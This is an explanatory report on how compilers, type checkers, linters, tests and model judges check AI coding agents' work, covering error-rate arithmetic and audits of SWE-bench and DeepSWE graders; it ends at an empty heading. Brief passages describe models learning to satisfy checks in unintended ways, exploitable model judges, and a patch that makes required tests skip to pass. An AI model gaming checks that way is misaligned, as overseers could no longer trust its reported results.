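# Checking the work of AI agents with tests, type checkers and other automated checks

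## What automated checks are and what each can decide

An automated check is a program that examines a piece of work and returns a result, usually pass or fail, without a person reading the work. Programmers have relied on such checks for decades, and the checks matter more now that AI agents write so much code. In this report, an agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), an editor or a database. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so people leave much of the decision to accept the work to automated checks.

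Every check compares the work with a reference, such as the grammar of a programming language, a list of known mistakes or a stored answer. That reference limits what the check can decide.

### The oracle problem

Deciding whether a program's output is right is often harder than running the program. Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever makes that decision, which can be a test, a reference answer, a second program or a person. An automated check can judge an output only if it already encodes the right answer, or enough of it to detect a wrong one. Elaine Weyuker gave the classic early statement of this problem in a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs, where either no oracle exists or working out the right answer independently takes too much work.

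*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by where their information comes from. An implicit oracle takes the least work because it relies on general knowledge. For example, a crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for, so a check for crashes needs no understanding of the task. (One exception is a crash triggered by a tool built to find crashes.) A derived oracle takes its information from something that already exists, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program. Comparing a program with an earlier version shows whether its behavior has changed, but this only helps check behavior that should have stayed the same. A specified oracle judges the program against a formal specification, an exact statement of what it should do, which most software lacks. The remaining kind is the human oracle,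 a person who looks at the output and knows, or can work out, what it should have been.

In most everyday tests, the oracle, or source of the expected result, is a person who works out the result once and writes it down. A program then compares the actual result with it each time the test runs. The expected result can also come from a second, trusted program, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a "reference program."

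### One small function and four checks

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to "take 10% off orders of $100 or more." The agent writes a Python function, but its first draft leaves out the colon required at the end of the opening line.

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can execute, and to do so it has to parse the code. Python performs this step just before it runs a program. It stops at the missing colon with a syntax error. The second draft has the colon, but also a stray pair of quotation marks:

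```python
def price(total: float) -> float:
    if total >= 100:
        return "total * 0.9"
    return total
```

This is grammatical Python, so it compiles. A customer with a $200 order would receive, as the price, the text "total * 0.9".

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression produces and looks for mismatches. The word `float` in the first line declares that the function takes a number and returns one, and the checker reports that one branch returns text. (In languages such as Java and Rust, the compiler does this job too.) The declaration is a very small specification, and the type checker can hold the code to that much and no more. In the third draft, every value is a number:

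```python
def price(total: float) -> float:
    if total >= 100:
        discounted = total * 0.9
    return total
```

The types agree, and nobody gets a discount.

A linter searches code for patterns that usually point to a mistake or that break a project's style rules. Here it flags `discounted`, a variable that receives a value no later line uses. The linter has no information about discounts. It only compares the form of the code with patterns that people have listed, and teams can add their own. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* gives the example of a rule against any database change that deletes a column without first copying its data elsewhere. No general-purpose linter would contain that rule. The fourth draft removes the unused variable and returns `total * 0.1`, so a $200 order now costs $20, but the linter reports no problem.

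The compiler, type checker and linter all read the code without running it (the last two are what programmers call static checks). Tests run it. A test suite is a set of small programs that call a project's code and compare what it does with what somebody expects. This one has two tests:

```python
def test_small_order():
    assert price(50) == 50

def test_large_order():
    assert price(200) == 180
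```

The second test fails because the function returns 20 and the test expects 180. The expected value, 180, is the oracle, which someone worked out by reading the request and doing the arithmetic. These tests would also have caught the faults in the second and third drafts, but the static checks found those faults without anyone having to work out an expected answer.

Then comes the fifth draft:

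```python
def price(total: float) -> float:
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The code compiles, the types agree, the linter reports nothing and both tests pass, but the code is still wrong. The request was for a discount on orders of $100 *or more*, and a customer whose order comes to exactly $100 pays the full $100 instead of $90. In the formal definition that Barr and colleagues use, an oracle is a partial function that returns true or false for some behavior and nothing for the rest. Neither test covers an order of exactly $100, so both return nothing for it. The suite still reports a pass, and a reader of that report cannot see that this case was not checked.

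A third test would close this gap. Metamorphic testing, which takes less work, might also close it. It checks a relation between outputs, so it needs no stored answer. For example, if an order already qualifies for the discount, doubling the order should double the price. The fifth draft breaks this rule because it charges $100 for a $100 order and $180 for a $200 order. But someone still has to try the rule on a $100 order, and they need to have read the request closely enough to know that $100 qualifies.

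A check built from the request can't settle a question the request leaves open. In the example, the request doesn't specify whether the $100 includes delivery, so somebody has to ask the owner.

Security scanners are static checks that look for patterns associated with vulnerabilities. Proof checkers verify a mathematical proof that a program meets its formal specification.

### From the agent to the reviewer

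An agent usually runs the checks itself while it works. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, describes a cycle in which the agent does some work, runs a check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. The check can be anything that returns a signal the agent can read, from a test suite to the exit code of a build (the number a command returns when it finishes, by convention zero for success). The guide warns that without a check, the agent stops when the work looks done, and every mistake remains until a person notices it. With the four checks above, an agent could have repaired the first four drafts of the discount function without help, and would then have stopped at the fifth.

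Some teams add a final check before anyone else sees the work. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests a separate verifier that starts without the history of the coding session, so that the assumptions behind the code don't bias the verdict.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the project. On GitHub, a website that hosts code for many projects, each pull request has separate tabs for the discussion, the check results and the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes.

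Opening the pull request typically starts continuous integration (CI), in which a service builds the project with the proposed change and runs the project's checks on it. GitHub's *Continuous integration* lists linters, security checks, functional tests and measurements of code coverage (how much of the code the tests execute) among the checks a project may run. Much of this repeats what the agent has already done, but CI runs on a machine the project chooses, so a pass does not depend on what the agent installed or left behind on its own machine.

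If a project makes a check mandatory, GitHub blocks the merge until that check passes. However, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not block the merge, even when the project requires it. A check may also have passed against an older version of the main code. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a strict setting that requires a proposed change to include the latest main code before it can merge. Under the alternative, loose setting, two changes may each pass separately and then fail together.

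After the checks run, a maintainer decides what enters the project and looks after it afterwards. A project can require a set number of approving reviews as well as passing checks. It can also have GitHub cancel an approval if a later revision changes the diff. That option is worth switching on when the author is an agent, because an agent can push another revision minutes after the reviewer has finished reading. By default, these rules don't apply to the project's administrators.

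### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Researchers who compare coding agents need to judge thousands of patches (proposed code changes), too many to ask a maintainer about each one. The best-known substitute for a maintainer's judgment is SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that use tests to grade agents' patches for real software issues (bug reports or feature requests). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built the original set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. They looked for merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Each task consists of the issue's text, the code before the fix, the human-written fix as the reference solution, and the tests that came with it.

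The agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the reference solution or the tests. It therefore cannot run those tests and revise its code until they pass, although that is how it ordinarily works.

To find out which tests matter, Jimenez and colleagues ran them twice, before and after applying the reference solution. They kept two groups:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the fix and passed after it. They stand for the issue itself.
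- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both times. They stand for everything the fix should leave alone.

In the discount example, suppose the fifth draft is the existing project and a customer reports that an order of exactly $100 gets no discount. A programmer changes `>` to `>=` and adds a test that `price(100)` equals 90. That test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so it is fail-to-pass. The tests for $50 and $200 pass on both, so they are pass-to-pass. Fail-to-pass tests record a human judgment, while pass-to-pass tests use the old version of the program as a derived oracle.

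The grading program restores the code to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the test files. It then reads the status of each test from the log. The patch resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. The current grading code, which SWE-bench's *Harness API* reproduces, gives a "partial" status to a patch that passes all of the pass-to-pass tests but only some of the fail-to-pass tests, and this does not count as resolving the task. The code is also stricter than GitHub about skipped tests. It accepts a skipped pass-to-pass test but counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, because otherwise a patch that made all of the fail-to-pass tests skip would count as a full solution.

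Some patches never get a pass-or-fail result. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* separates "unresolved" patches, where the tests ran and did not all pass, from "errors," where, for example, the patch would not apply or the run timed out. Anyone reading a score should look at both numbers, because an error may be due more to the set-up than to the fix.

A patch can be graded on only a few tests. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but only 40% have two or more, so in the other 60% only one test checks whether the patch resolved the issue. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, not the project's whole suite.

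### False accepts and false rejects

A check can be wrong in two ways. One is a false accept, in which a wrong output passes the check. Suppose an agent responds to the customer's report by changing the condition to `total > 99`. An order of $100 now costs $90, the orders of $50 and $200 cost the same as before, and all three tests pass. But an order of $99.50 now gets a discount that the owner never offered. Researchers call any patch that passes all the tests they ran on it a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

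If the programmer who wrote the reference solution also renamed the function `discounted_price`, and the hidden test calls it by the new name, an agent that fixes the condition perfectly but keeps the old name will fail. This is a false reject, a correct output that fails the check. To avoid such name mismatches, Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests call functions that first appear in the reference solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that other unstated requirements remained.

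Barr and colleagues define the same two ideas in logic. Let *G* be an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and *D* a real one. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*) for every behavior *a*, which means it makes no false accepts. *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*) for every *a*, which means it makes no false rejects. In general, no real oracle has both properties, though either is easy to get alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

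Since real checks fall short, what matters is how often they do:

- false accept rate = wrong outputs that pass ÷ all wrong outputs
- false reject rate = correct outputs that fail ÷ all correct outputs

If an agent produces 80 correct patches and 20 wrong ones, and the tests fail 4 of the correct patches and pass 5 of the wrong ones, the false reject rate is 4 in 80, or 5%, and the false accept rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to forget when somebody quotes only one of them.

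All five drafts of the discount function are wrong, so the share that passes each stage is that stage's false accept rate. The compiler alone passes four of the five. Adding the type checker brings that down to three, the linter to two and the tests to one. The example is built so that each check catches one more draft, but real faults are not spread so evenly. The rates are also harder to measure on real work, because someone first has to establish which outputs are wrong. That takes a better oracle than the check being measured, such as a larger test suite or an expert with time to read the code.

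## Working out how much a passing check is worth

Someone looking at a patch that has just passed needs to know what share of passing patches are correct. The false accept rate alone doesn't give this share, which also depends on how often the agent's patches are correct. In the example above, 76 correct patches and 5 wrong ones pass the tests, so 94% of the passing patches are correct. A weaker agent might produce 20 correct patches and 80 wrong ones. At the same error rates, 19 correct patches and 20 wrong ones would pass, so only 49% of the passing patches would be correct.

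### The chance that a passing output is correct

Let *p* be the share of an agent's outputs that are correct, *a* the false accept rate and *b* the false reject rate. Correct outputs that pass make up *p*(1 − *b*) of everything the agent produces, and wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − *p*)*a*. Dividing the correct passes by all the passes gives:

chance that a passing output is correct = *p*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

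Suppose a check makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time, so *a* = *b* = 0.1. If 60% of the outputs are correct, the chance that a passing output is correct is 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or 93%. If only 20% are correct, it is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%. Working out how much to trust a pass therefore requires knowing what share of the outputs are correct, as well as that the test suite is "90% accurate".

The effect of each error rate is easier to see in odds:

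correct passes ÷ wrong passes = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *b*) ÷ *a*]

If a check's false accept and false reject rates are both 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by nine. Halving the false accept rate doubles that factor to 18, while halving the false reject rate only raises it to 9.5. Passing a second check multiplies the odds again, but the second check's error rates have to be measured on outputs that passed the first, because wrong outputs that get past one check are often hard for a similar check to catch.

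The same reasoning applies to failures. The share of failing outputs that are correct is *pb* ÷ [*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]. With the 10% error rates, that is 14% when 60% of outputs are correct and 50% when 90% are. So as agents improve, a larger share of failures are mistakes by the check, and these are easy to mistake for the agent's errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in the study's own automated graders. Twenty-four of the defects caused correct work to be rejected. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

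A team sees only the share of outputs that pass, *s*, but can use it to calculate the share that are correct, *p* = (*s* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*). With the error rates above, a 58% pass rate means that 60% of outputs are correct. To estimate *a* and *b*, someone has to read a random sample of passes and failures closely. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. Even if 30 randomly chosen passes all turn out to be correct, the true share of passes that are wrong could still be close to 10%.

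### When to read a passing output

In this example, a review takes 30 minutes, the reviewer never makes a mistake, and 60% of outputs are correct (all three assumptions are made up to keep the arithmetic simple). Reading 100 outputs takes 3,000 minutes and yields 60 correct ones, or 50 minutes per correct output. Reading only the 58 outputs that pass takes 1,740 minutes and yields 54 correct ones, or about 32 minutes each, but the reviewer never sees the six correct outputs that failed the check.

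A check saves much more time when the agent is weak. If 20% of outputs are correct, reading every output takes 150 minutes per correct one, and reading only those that pass takes about 43. But no check can bring this below 30 minutes unless people accept some passing outputs without reading them.

Whether that pays depends on what a mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that a passing output is correct, *r* the cost of a review, and *L* the extra cost of accepting a wrong output instead of catching it at review. Accepting a pass unread costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reading it costs *r*. Skipping the review therefore pays when:

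*L* < *r* ÷ (1 − *q*)

With a 30-minute review, the limit is 435 minutes (a little over seven hours) if *q* = 93%, and about 98 minutes if *q* = 69%. A misplaced label on an internal page would probably take less than 98 minutes to put right, while a fault that overcharges customers could easily take more than 435.

Real reviewers miss some wrong passes, which makes reviewing worth less. If they catch only half, each limit doubles. A team that uses one average value of *q* for all its changes, from spelling fixes to payment code, will also skip reviews where *q* is low and *L* is high. It is safer to work out the rule separately for each kind of change.

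### Trying again until something passes

When an output fails, the easiest response is often to run the agent again and keep the first output that passes. If the attempts are independent and each is correct with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) explains that with a check that is always right, this is also the chance of solving the task, because the check picks out a correct attempt whenever there is one. A check that sometimes accepts wrong outputs can't do this reliably, because the first output that passes may be wrong.

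If an agent gets a hard task right on 2% of attempts (*p* = 0.02), and the tests pass 5% of wrong patches (*a* = 0.05) and all correct ones (*b* = 0), each attempt passes with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.069. In 20 attempts, there is about a 76% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.931^20). But only 29% of passes are correct (0.02 ÷ 0.069), whether they come on the first attempt or the twentieth. The team therefore ends up with a correct patch 22% of the time, a wrong one 54% of the time and nothing 24% of the time. With a perfect check, it would get a correct patch 33% of the time and nothing otherwise.

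With 200 attempts, at least one output would almost certainly pass, but a passing output would still be correct only 29% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) showed that any check that accepts some wrong outputs limits accuracy in this way, however much computing power a team uses.

False rejects do less harm when the check never accepts a wrong output, as with a proof checker, because the agent can keep trying. They matter more with ordinary tests. If the tests in this example also rejected half of the correct patches, the share of passes that are correct would fall from 29% to 17%, because a wrong patch would more often be the first to pass.

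All of this assumes that the agent doesn't learn from earlier attempts. An agent that reads a failed test and revises its patch may be more likely to get the next patch right. But it is also trying to pass the tests, so its wrong patches may be more likely to pass too.

### Why extra attempts lower the average

Allowing more attempts lowers the share of passes that are correct across many tasks, even though that share stays the same for each task. Suppose an agent has 50 easy tasks, where each attempt is correct 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, where each attempt is correct 2% of the time. The tests accept every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent stops working on a task once a patch passes.

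| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a pass | Correct | Wrong | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7 | 46.0 | 2.7 | 94% |
| 2 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 5.0 | 91% |
| 20 | 88.0 | 60.7 | 27.3 | 69% |

Nearly all the easy tasks pass within the first two attempts. After that, almost every new pass comes from a hard task, where most passes are wrong. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, the total value is about 43 after one attempt, 46 after two and 33 after 20, so the agent should stop after two.

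Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real outputs. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, as the check, then used much larger test suites for the same exercises to find which passing solutions were correct. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. For some models, they were wrong so often that unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

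They then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong solution that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero. An attempt is worth making only if the ratio of correct to wrong passes is higher than the penalty. On the hard task above, that ratio is about 0.4, so even at a penalty of 1, every attempt loses value on average.

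Much of the gap between models came from exercises with poor tests. Wrong acceptances also rose sharply with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The models are old and the exercises are far smaller than an agent's usual work, so the best numbers of attempts won't carry over to current agents. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic. A stronger model raises it by being right more often, but only a check with no wrong acceptances removes it.

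### Choosing among several patches

An agent that has time to write several patches wastes information if it keeps the first one that passes. According to *EET* (2026), coding agents commonly write several patches and choose among them with reproduction tests, which recreate the reported bug, and regression tests, which check that existing behavior still works. When more than one patch passes, the agent needs another way to choose among them, often a model judge, which is an AI model that reads the attempts and scores them.

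*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on the usual judge, which gives each attempt a single whole-number score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a command-line shell, 27% of comparisons by such a judge ended in a tie. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. They also repeated each comparison eight times and scored three criteria separately.

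| Benchmark and attempts per task | Average attempt | Judge's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The judge achieved 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The three SWE-bench patches came from different models, the best of which scores 76.8% alone. Running all three models and judging the results added only 1.4 points to that score.

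Finer scores also break some ties in favor of the wrong attempt. Kwok and colleagues had a correct and a wrong attempt at one database task compared 100 times with each kind of score. With whole-number scores, the correct attempt scored higher 12 times, the wrong one never did, and the other 88 comparisons were ties. With finer scores, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Repeating a judgment evens out random variation but not consistent bias, and accuracy on pairs of attempts rose only from 74.7% with one judgment to 77.5% with 16.

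Another option is to choose among several attempts by voting. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes a way to do this without running any code. The method feeds four patches back into the model that wrote them, compares the model's internal activity on each, and submits the patch that agrees most with the others. The main weakness of voting, according to *EGSS* (2026), is that several attempts may converge on the same plausible but wrong fix. This is a real risk when one model writes every patch, because it may misread the request the same way each time.

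In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent writes a checklist for the task, and a model then scores 16 patches against it. Patches chosen this way resolved 40.6% of tasks when one Qwen model wrote the patches and 54.2% when another did, compared with 33.6% and 49.0% when patches were chosen using agent-written tests.

A judge that is good at choosing the best patch may still be bad at telling whether that patch is good enough to accept. If all 16 patches are wrong, it still ranks one first. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a judge that runs no code, therefore separately measures how well the judge tells correct work from incorrect and how closely its scores match the real chance of being correct. The rule for skipping a review depends on scores that match the real chance, because it takes *q* as an input.

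Some model judges do well at both accepting and rejecting results. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents must produce inputs that trigger known kinds of security flaw. In one run with 106 correct results, a strict rule accepted 52 results, of which 50 were correct, and a model judge accepted 102, of which 99 were correct. A pass from either was about equally reliable (96% and 97%), but the rule rejected 53% of the correct results and the judge only 7%. These figures may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the same manual review settled the right answers and corrected the judge's verdicts.

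### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The most widely quoted error rates for a coding benchmark come from Datacurve, a startup that builds training data for AI models. In May 2026 it released a benchmark, DeepSWE, and an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. Epoch AI, a research group, describes DeepSWE as 113 long tasks, all written from scratch, from 91 open-source projects. Each task has a hand-written grader that checks how the code behaves, so the agent can choose its own implementation.

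According to VentureBeat, Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE by taking 30 random tasks from each and running three attempts at each task with ten model configurations. A model judge then decided whether each patch solved the task. The audit found 8.5% false positives (false accepts) and 24% false negatives (false rejects) on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% on DeepSWE.

It is easy to mistake these numbers for the two error rates defined earlier. VentureBeat words them as shares of wrong and of correct solutions, but also reports that about a third of all the reviewed verdicts were wrong. Both can't be true. The overall share of wrong verdicts always lies between the false accept rate and the false reject rate, so it could not be higher than 24%. The figures only fit if both are shares of all trials, since 8.5% and 24% then add up to 32.5%. The trial counts in Noqta's *AI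 Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, are consistent with this. It gives 789 trials for SWE-bench Pro, and 67 and 189 of those round to the two percentages. (The post itself takes the 8.5% to be a share of passes, which is a different mistake.)

The real error rates then depend on how many of the audited trials passed. The table works them out for three assumed pass rates.

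| Assumed pass rate | False accept rate | False reject rate | Passes that are correct | Failures that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% | 43% | 79% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% | 83% | 48% |
| 60% | 35% | 32% | 86% | 60% |

Whichever row is closest, both rates are much worse than you would expect from the headline figures. About four in five of the solutions that passed were correct, and so were roughly half of those that failed. In one of the false rejects that VentureBeat describes, the tests tried to import a private helper function that an agent's correct solution did not have, which resembles the renamed function in the discount example.

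The numbers are best treated as rough. The 789 trials come from only 30 tasks, so one badly written test can spoil more than two dozen verdicts. (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken, measured as a share of tasks, not of trials.) Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the result.

The judge can be wrong too. According to the notes published with *DeepSWE* (2026), a talk by Datacurve engineer Shi, the company's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the graders and the judge, which is not the same as a true error rate. Model judges can also be inconsistent. In *Veritas* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave the judge of another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, the same input twice, and it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks.

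However, random mistakes by the judge can't explain most of the gap. Datacurve's judge disagreed with DeepSWE's graders in only 1.4% of trials, and a judge that often erred at random would have disagreed far more. The judge's mistakes could explain most of the gap only if it were worse at SWE-bench Pro's tasks in particular. That is possible, but it seems unlikely to account for a 23-fold difference.

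*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of the SWE-Gym collection of training tasks, sets a stricter standard for calling a test faulty. When a model suspects a fault, the auditors have to confirm it by running something, such as a different fix that the tests reject. Models still decide whether that fix is reasonable.

### Whether DeepSWE's own graders hold up

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on DeepSWE. They removed one hunk (a block of neighboring changes) at a time from each reference solution and graded what was left. On 36 of the 106 tasks they could use, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. They nevertheless judged DeepSWE's graders the strongest of the official ones they examined.

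This result and the 0.3% figure can both be right, because Datacurve counted wrong acceptances among patches that agents wrote, while Zhang and colleagues counted tasks where at least one of several deliberate near misses passed. A false accept rate depends on which wrong outputs are being checked, so it can rise when a different agent makes subtler mistakes. Some of the missing hunks may also have been harmless. Zhang and colleagues checked 44 altered reference solutions that Terminal-Bench's official tests had accepted, and 34 still met every requirement.

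A cheaper check is to grade the reference solutions unaltered. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this days after the release, in under an hour and for less than a dollar. At first all 113 failed because of a fault in Kim's own setup. After Kim fixed it, four still failed for unclear reasons. In June, Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced that the company had removed unreliable tests and moved grading to a clean environment. Most scores changed by only a few points, and the top score for GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67%.

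### Is checking still easier than producing?

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, argues that checking a coding agent's work has become harder than producing it. People have long assumed that checking is easier, as it is with a sudoku, which takes a minute to check and much longer to solve. Running an agent until its work passes a check only makes sense if that assumption holds.

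The team gives two reasons. The first is that a check is only a proxy for what a person wants, and people often can't state everything they want until they see a result that lacks some of it. The second is that when developers reward a model for passing a check, the model learns to satisfy the check, including in ways nobody intended, so the check becomes less reliable as the model improves. The team argues that a good check has to be practical to run at scale, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit, and that each existing kind lacks one of these. Tests cover only a small part of what people want, model judges can be exploited, and there are too few expert reviewers.

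There is good evidence that agents can now produce more correct work than checks can identify. Kwok and colleagues pooled all the attempts on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard and found at least one correct attempt for 98.9% of the tasks, but a way to identify it was missing. The Qwen Team's judge also did much better at deciding whether a request was clear (scores of 91 to 95 out of 100) than at deciding whether the tests matched it (75 to 81).

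The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as intended. This support is weaker than it seems, because the theorem only rules out any single method that works for all programs. A person or a proof checker can still settle many individual cases.

The results from Kwok and colleagues are also evidence against a complete reversal. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts by GPT-5.5, a newer and more expensive model, and this still improved GPT-5.5's score. So a model can sometimes recognize better work than it could produce. But the judge only had to compare attempts, which is easier than deciding whether any one of them is good enough, and it achieved well under half of the possible gain.

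The disagreement is partly about what counts as checking. Comparing an output with a complete, exact specification is still usually easier than producing the output, and proof checkers do this reliably. The Qwen Team mostly describes the harder job of finding out whether the output is what somebody wanted. A team that uses an agent without training it can ignore most of the second reason, but the first still applies.

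## Running the compiler, type checker and linter first

The compiler, type checker and linter should run before any other check because they finish in seconds on most projects, although a large C++ or Rust program can take much longer to compile. Tests also can't run on code that doesn't compile. These tools work even when a project has no tests, and they usually report the faulty line, so an agent can start there.

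### What a type checker proves

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote a TypeScript function much like this one, which should find the largest divisor of a number other than the number itself:

```typescript
function largest_divisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = n - 1; i > 0; i--) {
    if (n % i === 0) return i;
  }
}
```

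If `n` is 1 or less, the loop never runs and the function returns nothing. With strict checking on, TypeScript reports an error, because the first line declares that the function returns a number. The type checker examines every path through the code, so it finds this fault without trying any value of `n`, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody chose.

Adding `return 1;` after the loop removes the error, but so would `return -7;`. The type checker can prove that the function always returns a number, but the type `number` doesn't specify which one. A team can make its types more precise, for example by declaring separate types for dollars and cents so that the checker reports any code that mixes them up. But ordinary types can't specify that a discount starts at exactly $100.

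Type checkers also reject some code that works. In JavaScript, multiplying the text "5" by 2 gives 10, and some old programs rely on this, but TypeScript reports it as an error.

### What models do with compiler errors

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured how much a compiler helps. They gave 16 models 699 small C programming tasks. The models had between 135 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading models have. In one run, each model had one attempt at each task, without help. In another, whenever the code failed to compile, the model received its code and the error message and tried again, up to five attempts.

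The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, and most of the gain came within three attempts. Kjellberg and colleagues then sorted the failures on the tasks where the compiler had helped most. Across all models, the number of erroneous solutions to these tasks fell from 948 to 334.

| Kind of failure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Call to a function that doesn't exist, or no main function | 86.8% |
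| Syntax error | 75.5% |
| No code in the answer | 66.5% |
| Code in the wrong language | 43.6% |
| Code not properly separated from the text around it | 35.7% |

The compiler helped most when its message pointed to a specific repair. It helped less when, for example, a model wrote Python instead of C, because the compiler then reports a list of syntax errors without identifying the wrong language as the cause. The overall drop is larger than it would be on typical tasks, because it was measured on the tasks that improved most.

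Kjellberg and colleagues checked the programs for three tasks by hand, 48 written without the compiler and 48 written with it. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. The rest were partly correct.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, found the same pattern in a much larger collection. They classified 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed, which seven models had written for programming-contest problems. The most common compilation errors depended on the language:

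| Share of compilation errors | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 35.5% | 56.6% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Mismatched types | 21.9% | 20.3% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 10.4% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Breach of Rust's ownership rules | – | – | – | 16.7% |

C and C++ programs need an import even to print a line of text, while Java and Rust load many common features automatically. After feedback, missing-import errors went away in 80% of cases, but only 12% of the programs then passed all their tests. Type-mismatch errors went away in 66% of cases, and 8% of those programs then passed all their tests.

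Type checkers miss some faults, such as numeric overflow, which happens when a result is too large for its type to hold. Overflow caused 44% of the runtime errors in Rust, but only about 4% to 5% in C, C++ and Java. Rust's debug builds stop the program when a number overflows, while programs in the other three languages usually continue with a wrong value.

Most of these models are old, and the newest, gpt-oss-120b, made only one missing-import error in C++, while each of the others made at least 198. But code from current models still needs to be checked with a compiler. In an experiment from Wynter's *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Claude agents repaired faulty code without being able to compile it. Of the 851 repairs that looked successful, 50 did not compile, and all 50 were in Rust or C++.

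### Where the 94% figure comes from

Articles about AI coding often repeat that 94% of the compilation errors in AI-written code are type errors. The figure comes from Mündler and colleagues, who tested only TypeScript. They gave short exercises to six open-weight models: three sizes of Gemma 2, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. On average, 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors, and the researchers attributed the other 94% to failed type checks. This broad category includes undeclared names and missing return statements, and would probably include many of the missing imports that Nogueira and colleagues counted separately.

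GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* gives the figure without naming the language or the models, and asks readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away." But most wrong programs compile. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, failed about 130 of its 636 attempts at the HumanEval exercises, and only 17 of its programs didn't compile.

Mündler and colleagues also tested a way to prevent most of these errors. Their method blocks any continuation that could not become a correctly typed program as the model writes. When models wrote new programs, the method cut compilation errors by more than half, but it raised the share of correct programs by only about 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, that share rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

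### When type checking slows an agent down

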